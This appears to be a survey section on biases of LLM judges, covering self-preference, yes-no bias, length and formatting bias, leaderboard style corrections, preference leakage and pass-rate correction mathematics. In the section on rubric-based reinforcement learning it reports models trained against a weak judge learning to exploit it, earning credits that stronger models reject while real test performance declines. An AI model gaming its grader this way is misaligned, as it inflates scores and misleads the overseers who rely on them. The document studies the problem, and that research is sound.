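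*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had Sonnet 4.5 and three other judges score customer-service conversations by 25 AI agents from 1 to 7. A mostly automatic check recorded whether each agent had completed the customer's task. Sonnet 4.5's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.92 with their success rates, so it could tell strong agents from weak ones. But no judge reliably ordered the 11 best agents, whose success rates were close together.

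Sonnet 4.5 gave Claude agents 0.67 points more than it gave other agents, relative to GPT-5.4's scores. For example, if it scored the other agents half a point higher than GPT-5.4 did, it scored Claude agents about 1.17 points higher. None of the agents was Sonnet 4.5 itself, so this would be a preference for other Claude models.

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the gap to the Claude judge, but a comparison of two judges can't show which judge's scores are skewed. GPT-5.4 may have underrated Claude agents or overrated GPT agents. Its successor, GPT-5.5, ranked the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 eighth and ninth, although they had completed the most tasks. Whatever the cause, a difference of two thirds of a point could decide whether an agent passes a fixed threshold, even when the overall ranking hardly changes.

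### Yes-no bias in moral judgments

Many binary graders ask for a "yes" or a "no", and a model may favour one of those words whatever the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas about matters such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. The main analysis used 18 of them. After reading a dilemma, the model answered either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action, each time in a new conversation. A model that approves should say yes to the first question and no to the second. The bias can be written as:

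$$\text{bias} = P(\text{yes to "approve"}) + P(\text{yes to "oppose"}) - 1$$

A consistent model scores 0, one that always answers no scores −1, and one that always answers yes scores 1. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.908, the largest bias in the study. It answered yes about 5% of the time across the two questions.

The prompt ended with "yes or no", so "no" was both a particular word and the last option. To separate these, Huang also used "no or yes". If the model is drawn to the word "no", the bias keeps its direction when the order changes. If it is drawn to the last option, the bias reverses. The average of the two results therefore gives the effect of the word, and half their difference gives the effect of position:

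| Sonnet 4.5 | Ending "yes or no" | Effect of the word | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | −0.908 | −0.696 | −0.212 |
| With reasoning | −0.221 | −0.148 | −0.073 |

About three quarters of the bias without reasoning came from the word. The exact size is uncertain because Huang couldn't score all the replies.

Huang gives two reasons to doubt that saying no twice is a sincere answer from a model that neither approves nor opposes. First, when models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of replies across the study committed to a course of action. Second, GPT-5.4 mini was about as undecided on these dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, yet it showed almost no effect of the word (−0.03).

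Reasoning reduced both effects, though the experiment doesn't establish how. Most likely, a model without reasoning has to give its verdict in its first word, so a tendency to write "no" can decide a close case. Reasoning lets the model choose a course of action before picking the word that expresses it. This fits another of Huang's results, in which Sonnet 4.5's bias toward arbitrary answer words fell from 0.38 to about zero when it reasoned.

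Sonnet 4.6 had a much smaller bias, between −0.288 and −0.184 depending on the reasoning setting. Sonnet 5 scored only +0.068 without reasoning and +0.116 at low effort, where it almost never reasoned. But it had a different bias that this test can't detect. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their meaning and order, Sonnet 5 leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.26 and 0.32, while Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear lean (+0.04).

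The models in this study answered dilemmas rather than grading answers, so the figures can't be applied to judging. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas, and the bias towards "no" shrinks when a model has a firm view. In a judge, the bias would probably matter little for answers that are plainly right or wrong, and more for borderline ones, where it could make the judge fail answers that should pass. A team can test for this by asking the judge both whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect.

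The even-handedness test may have a similar problem. Anthropic takes Sonnet 4.5's verdict from the next token, without letting it reason first, and lists the even-handed option last of three. A bias towards the last option would raise every model's score. Huang found that the direction of such biases changes with the labels, so Sonnet 4.5 may not favour the last option here, but Anthropic doesn't report testing the options in a different order.

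### Preferences in style and length

Dev and colleagues tested how Sonnet 4.5 responds to changes in layout and length, with about ten samples per test. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, it gave the expected score only 37% of the time on average, compared with 48% to 53% for three other judges. The researchers conclude that judges are more sensitive to formatting than to paraphrasing.

The essay results don't support that conclusion for Sonnet 4.5. Its scores were off by 0.9 points on average even when the essays were unchanged. Three changes to spacing and indentation produced average errors of 1.7, 0.5 and 0.6 points, so two of them were smaller than the error on unchanged essays. Longer and shorter versions both produced errors of 1.3 points. These figures don't show whether the scores were too high or too low, so we can't tell from them whether Sonnet 4.5 prefers long essays or short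 ones.

The six judges in Gao and colleagues' experiment, including Sonnet 4.5, usually scored padded answers slightly lower, but the experiment was a poor test of whether padding can raise scores.

Evidence on length preference in related models is mixed. Soumik found that Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise answers, but *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, found that it chose the longer answer 6.6 percentage points more often than people did. Both could be right, because Soumik tested answers padded without new facts and *PRIMEAPE* used ordinary answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), lengthening the better of two answers affected Sonnet 5.5's verdicts by 14 points, while lengthening the worse one affected them by only 1 point. This suggests that Sonnet 5.5 penalises padding more than it rewards it. None of these findings establishes how Sonnet 4.5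 judges ordinary answers of different lengths.

Sonnet 4.5 may well have a strong preference for markdown, but this is only an inference from the formatting results for Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A bias can change considerably from one version to the next. In the system card's tests, for example, Sonnet 4 favoured itself much more than Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that relies on Sonnet 4.5 can check for this preference by having it compare the same answers in markdown and in plain prose.

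## How a judge's preferences enter rankings and trained models

A leaderboard ranks models by how often their answers beat other models' answers. When a judge model picks the winners, its preferences for certain formatting or lengths can move a model up or down the ranking. Developers who train a model on the judge's scores also train it to produce the formatting and length the judge prefers.

### From a preference to a win rate

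Suppose models A and B write equally good answers, but A uses headings and lists in 80% of its answers and B in 30%. When only one of two answers has formatting, the judge picks the formatted one 84% of the time. This rate matches Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown in Soumik's experiment, if Sonnet 4 never called a tie. When both answers or neither have formatting, the judge picks each model half the time.

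| Which answer has formatting | Share of comparisons | A wins | Contribution to A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 84% | 47% |
| Only B's | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 16% | 1% |
| Both or neither | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **67%** |

A therefore beats an equally good model 67% of the time. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the shares of answers with formatting and $p$ is the rate at which the judge picks the formatted answer, then:

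$$\text{A's win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (f_A - f_B)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A judge's formatting preference, however strong, cancels out on average when both models format equally often. A judge with a strong style bias can therefore be adequate for comparing two versions of one model but misleading for comparing models from different developers. Even when the preference cancels out, it still decides individual comparisons if each model formats only some of its answers, which makes a real difference in quality harder to detect.

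The preference can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B is better and wins 60% of comparisons when both answers have the same formatting. If formatting multiplies an answer's odds of winning by the same factor as before (84 to 16, or 5.25), A wins about 59% of all comparisons. B would have to win about 71% of the equally formatted comparisons to tie with A overall.

### Length control on AlpacaEval

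The judge's preference for length affected scores on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard from 2023. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a developer could change the score. They asked the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared the results with its standard answers. The concise version won 22.9% of the time and the detailed one 64.3%.

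Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$P(\text{judge prefers model } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\Big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of the difference in length, which tanh flattens so that an enormous difference counts little more than a large one. The third allows for some requests being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression, set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all 805 requests. The result estimates how often the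 judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The leaderboard of March 2024 changed considerably:

| Model | Average length relative to baseline | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
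| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |

The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that some of them had exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the two leaderboards had 38 models in common and the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard because its human voters have their own stylistic preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a judge's ratings can match popular taste without measuring much else.

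### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's votes come from people, but the same kind of regression applies. Its standard ranking gives each model a single strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one model should beat the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

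Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. LMSYS, which then ran the site, divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 words against 40 counts as a much larger gap than 500 against 520. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
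|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, and the others were smaller. The estimated preference for lists depends on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

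The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, still uses such corrections but has adapted them to different leaderboards. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned the search leaderboard to the uncorrected method in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

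Arena launched AutoEval, an automatic judge, on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of earlier votes to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena tested it on models released after April 2026 and found a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live votes. Its text judge also predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5. But a judge trained to reproduce votes probably also learns the voters' taste for length and formatting, so this agreement doesn't remove the need for a style correction.

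### Why a correction can remove merit

Regression can't distinguish an answer that won because it was long from one that won because the extra length made it better. LMSYS give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. If people prefer such answers because they are right, the regression attributes part of that preference to length, and the corrected score penalises the model for showing its working.

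Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could exploit this confusion. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression attributed the bad results to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at normal length. GPT-4's win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncontrolled rate.

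A more direct approach is to measure accuracy alongside style. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. They had the model GLM 5.2 score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and included this score in a regression with 13 style features. Users valued accuracy most, but style also mattered, and users differed in their tastes for length and tables.

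This separates accuracy from style only as well as GLM 5.2 does. If the model overrates the accuracy of well-formatted answers, some of the effect of formatting will appear as an effect of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2, but it could also overrate well-formatted answers.

Differences between users also make it harder to call every stylistic preference a bias. In a simulation, Fradkin and colleagues picked the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt. The chosen answers beat those of the best single model 65% of the time when the selection took account of the user's tastes, and 54% of the time when it used only the prompt. A ranking meant to predict which model people will enjoy using should therefore keep some of the effect of style, unlike a ranking of factual accuracy.

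### Judges reward different features

A correction estimated for one judge may not suit another. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared four judge models with human voters on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The answers came from SciArena, where researchers vote on AI models' answers with citations. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A regression estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed when it exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on one feature, with the other features held constant.

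| Grader | Citations spread over more sources | More citations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | no clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | no clear effect |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four judges rewarded a variety of sources more than people did, although only the people could open the sources. The judges disagreed about the number of citations, so a model that cites heavily would do much worse with Skywork as judge than with Gemma. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, hardly did. Length had no clear effect on the human votes.

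Telling the judges to disregard length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged. The results are observational, so answers with more varied sources may have been better in ways the regression didn't measure.

Changing the judge doesn't always change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order, though the gaps between models varied. Mistral Large put the top three models within 5 points of one another, while Claude 3 Opus put them almost 22 points apart.

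### Training on a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This process then repeats. A judge's preference that hardly matters in one evaluation can have a large effect on the trained model, because it pushes the model in the same direction every time.

Suppose a model formats 30% of its answers and writes eight equally good answers to each prompt. If the judge scores formatted answers a hundredth of a point higher, a formatted answer gets the top score unless all eight are plain, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A model trained to imitate only the top answers would format about 94% of its answers after one round. Differences in quality between real answers would slow this shift.

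Developers can also tune models to a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some developers can overfit to Arena because they have more access to its data than others. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Leaderboard data can't show how much of a model's rank comes from such tuning, because the models also differ in size, training data, ability and style. A training experiment can avoid this problem by training copies of the same model and changing only the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also build known biases into the judge, so they can identify which bias the model is exploiting and when the exploitation starts.

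In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge.

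Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted those that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

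The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because some new credits are random errors that the judge would make even if the model weren't learning to exploit it. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak judge's own scores didn't indicate that training should stop. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

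In 36% of 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge making this error would pass the answer "Alexander Fleming" on the criterion "names Fleming and gives 1928". The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell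 by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Language models made these judgments, and no people compared the two sets of answers. The models also rated conciseness separately, which may have made them more critical of long answers than a typical reader. Even so, the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another way a rubric can reward bad answers. When a score adds up separate criteria, an answer can make up for missing a critical one by meeting several easy ones.

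### Models trained on a judge's own answers

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences by learning from answers that the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the copies, or "students", against one another. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 14B in place of Mistral 7B.

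On AlpacaEval's questions, the choice of judge determined which of two Mistral students ranked higher. GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, but GPT-4o's student won only 36.8% when Gemini was the judge.

Li and colleagues' leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The excess is expressed as a percentage of that average, and the score is the mean of the two judges' excesses. For this pair, the excess was 19.9% for GPT-4o and 16.9% for Gemini, which gives a score of 18.4%. Averaged over AlpacaEval and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Mistral students' scores were 23.6% for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

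The score can't show which judge is biased, because both halves of the score come from the same disagreement between the judges. If GPT-4o were neutral and Gemini strongly favoured its own student, the score would still be positive. A check against human votes on 100 questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased and Llama the least, which fits the scores for the three pairs.

For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

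| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the type of training, and it fell to 5.2% when the original models chose between pairs of answers instead of writing answers for the students to imitate. A student seems to pick up more of a judge's style by imitating its answers than by learning from its choices.

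The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so recognition is an unlikely cause. Style is a more likely one, because rewriting the answers to remove their stylistic features cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

Leakage probably affects public leaderboards too, but the evidence is weak. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena. The gap is small and covers only three models, so other differences between the leaderboards could explain it.

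The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the training data, but developers often don't disclose where their data came from. Li and colleagues also tested remedies, with GPT-4 judging human-labelled answers. Warning the judge against favouritism didn't help. Estimating its bias from similar labelled examples and adjusting its verdicts to compensate reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

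## The mathematics of a correct-or-incorrect score

A researcher can estimate two rates for a binary judge if people have also graded some of the answers it graded. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. These rates and a model's true accuracy determine the score that the judge will give the model on average.

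### From true accuracy to the reported pass rate

If a share $p$ of a model's answers are right, the judge passes $p \cdot Se$ of all answers correctly and $(1-p)(1-Sp)$ by mistake. The reported pass rate $q$ is the sum:

$$q = p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The judge passes 57 of the 60 right answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so it reports a score of 61%. This is close to the true 60% only because the three false fails and four false passes nearly cancel out.

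A second model is equally accurate but writes more fluently, and the judge marks only 80% of its wrong answers as incorrect. The judge passes 57 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a score of 65%. It graded 91% of the two models' answers correctly, yet it scored the second model four points higher than the equally accurate first. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains, the bias in a comparison depends on how the errors differ between the two groups, which can't be determined from the judge's overall accuracy.

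Rearranging the formula shows what happens to models of different ability:

$$q = (1-Sp) + p\,(Se + Sp - 1)$$

The bracket, known as Youden's J, is 0.85 for the first model. A real improvement of 10 points therefore raises the reported score by only 8.5. The judge also overrates weak models and underrates strong ones:

| True accuracy | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

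The two figures are equal only at an accuracy of $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, which is about 67% here.

### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the first model, (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.60, the true accuracy.

The correction needs human labels, because sensitivity and specificity have to come from answers that both people and the judge have graded. The labelled set must contain enough right answers to estimate sensitivity and enough wrong ones to estimate specificity. If the judge grades so many answers that chance variation in $q$ is negligible, the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reduces to:

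$$\text{standard error}^2 \approx \frac{(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled wrong and right answers. With 100 of each, the 95% margin of error for the first model is about 4 percentage points. With a weaker judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70), it is about 8 points. Without a judge, human grades on 200 randomly chosen answers would give a margin of about 7 points. Adding a good judge therefore gives a more precise result than the human labels alone, but adding a poor one can make the result less precise.

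*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges tested on this task was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval.

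The correction allows the labelled set and the test to contain different proportions of right answers, as they might when a team labels an old model's answers and then tests a more accurate model. However, the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets, and they can change with the prompt as well as with the answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), adding long examples to the prompt for a set of judges cut the share of their errors that were lenient from 81% to 52%, while accuracy stayed near 96%.

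Three evaluations from 2026 show how the correction works in practice:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, on the assumption that they were constant throughout.
- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.
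- *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that looked for defects in the work of customer-facing agents. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover these, because with $q = 0$ its numerator is $Sp - 1$, which is never above zero.

### When error rates differ between models

Measuring error rates on one model and reusing them for another saves labels, but it can make a comparison worse. When two models share the same values of Se and Sp, the difference between their corrected scores is:

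$$p_A - p_B = \frac{q_A - q_B}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For any judge better than chance, the denominator is between 0 and 1. Applying the same correction to both models therefore enlarges the reported gap and never changes which model is ahead. Correcting the fluent model's 65% with the first model's error rates gives 64.7%, and the false lead grows from 4 points to 4.7. Using the fluent model's own specificity of 0.80 gives the correct value, (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.60.

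*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger failure on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing their final answers. It marked 99% of Qwen's right answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's.

| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
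| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

(The leads in the last two rows are separate estimates, so they needn't equal the difference between the columns.)

The last row looks better, but the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. Gemma's J was only 0.094, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates.

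Some of the judge's "errors" may have been reasonable, because the judge was asked whether the reasoning was sufficient, while Fiedler counted an answer as right if its final option was correct. Gemma may have chosen the correct option after giving weak reasons. That would explain why the error rates differed, but the shared correction would still rank the models' accuracy incorrectly.

Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before using shared values, though even this check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the models' J values did not differ significantly and their true accuracies were almost equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

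A method called PPI++ was more reliable. It starts with each model's accuracy on its own human-graded answers, then adjusts that accuracy according to how the judge's pass rate differs between those answers and the rest. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate moves closer to the human-graded accuracy. On biology, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 points. It also needs new human labels for every model, which a shared correction was meant to avoid.

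### When an answer must meet every criterion

Small judging errors compound when an answer has to meet every criterion in a rubric. If the judge wrongly fails each of ten criteria 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer passes with probability:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The judge recognizes 95% of the criteria that an answer meets, but passes only 60% of fully correct answers. A model that answered 60% of questions perfectly would therefore score about 36% if the judge never passed a wrong answer.

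This calculation assumes that the judge's errors on different criteria are independent. If its false fails always fell on the same answers, a perfect answer would still pass 95% of the time. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the calculation on reports about security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. Across 12 versions of its rubrics, multiplying the pass rates of the individual criteria predicted, to within 2 percentage points, the share of correct reports that passed.

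The same calculation suggests a problem for Legal Research Bench, which has the same rule and about seven or eight criteria per answer. Its judge wrongly fails about 10% of the criteria that an answer meets, so a perfect answer would pass less than half the time if the errors were independent.

One remedy is to allow a single failed criterion. In the ten-criterion example, this raises a perfect answer's chance of passing from 60% to 91%. With a rubric that a language model had written for the security reports, it raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Many of that rubric's criteria required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weakness. But allowing one failure can also let an answer with a serious defect pass.

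Asgari and colleagues also derive a way to find which criteria cause false fails. They divide the blame for each false fail equally among the criteria that the judge marked as unmet, so if the judge marks three criteria as unmet for a correct report, each gets a third. This equal split is the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. A criterion's share is the probability that it is the first to make the report fail when the criteria are added one at a time in random order. Each of the three is equally likely to come first, so their shares are equal.

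Overall accuracy can hide the problem when most of the test reports are flawed. The model-written rubric, which caught 98.6% of flawed reports, would be 89% accurate if nine out of ten reports were flawed, but only 52% accurate if half were.

### The score behind a verdict

Even a judge that makes no mistakes loses information when it reports only pass or fail. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) assumes that the judge gives each answer a hidden score $S$ on a criterion and passes it if $S$ is above a cutoff $\tau$.

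Suppose the cutoff is 6 and two answers score 5 and 7. If every score moves twice as far from the cutoff, the answers score 4 and 8, but the first still fails and the second still passes. In general, a stretch by a factor $d$ replaces each score with:

$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau), \qquad d > 0$$

Multiplying every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive factor moves no score across the cutoff, so no verdict changes. If there are several criteria, each can have its own factor, and the same criteria will still pass together. A factor below 1 moves scores towards the cutoff, so failing answers can become much better, and passing ones worse, without changing the reported results.

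A third grade can expose the change. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and scores between 3 and 6 now count as "partly met":

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average hidden score | 5 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 4 |
| Met (above 6) | 31% | 31% |
| Partly met (3 to 6) | 53% | 29% |
| Not met (below 3) | 16% | 40% |

Model B's scores are model A's stretched by a factor of 2. The pass rate can't distinguish the two models, because it depends only on how many standard deviations the average is from the cutoff, which is half for both. A second cutoff creates a third grade and gives a second such distance. Because the cutoffs are known to be 3 points apart, the two distances determine the standard deviation and then the average. Cole proves that, for bell-shaped scores and fixed cutoffs, three grades are enough to distinguish a model's scores from any stretched version of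 them.

Finer scales still can't distinguish some artificial gains from real ones. Cole assumes each criterion partly reflects a shared quality of the answer. If a real improvement raises the score for soundness by 0.8 and the score for presentation by 0.4, a confident style that raised both by the same amounts would be indistinguishable from it, even with exact, continuous scores. Only outside evidence, such as reference answers or human grading, can show which change occurred.

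Cole tested the theory while training the small model Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, SciBench (a college-level science test) and HealthBench. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria for mathematics and science and four for health. Cole estimated the hidden scores from 8,192 early answers on each of MATH-500 and SciBench, then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. This made 14 constructed cases, seven for each of the two tests.

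None of the 14 stretches changed the binary verdicts, because they were designed not to, but all 14 were visible with three grades. With 1,024 answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test using the three grades would detect any of the stretches at least 96.5% of the time on MATH-500 and 97.7% on SciBench. However, the test was given the exact distribution of grades before and after each stretch. A real monitor would have to estimate these distributions and would detect the stretches less often.

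Cole also constructed an example of the shift that no scale can detect. Two hypothetical models differed by about 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy, but each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades had the same frequency for both. Four searches through answers from training found no natural example that matched a real improvement exactly. Such a shift is therefore mathematically possible, but it is unknown whether ordinary training would produce one.

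The assumption of a shared quality also had mixed support. Cole compared how well it predicted changes in the grades during training with a simpler prediction that nothing would change. Lower errors are better:

| Test | Error with a shared quality | Error assuming no change | Error expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.013 |
| SciBench | 0.076 | 0.314 | 0.013 |
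| HealthBench | 0.142 | 0.106 | 0.010 |

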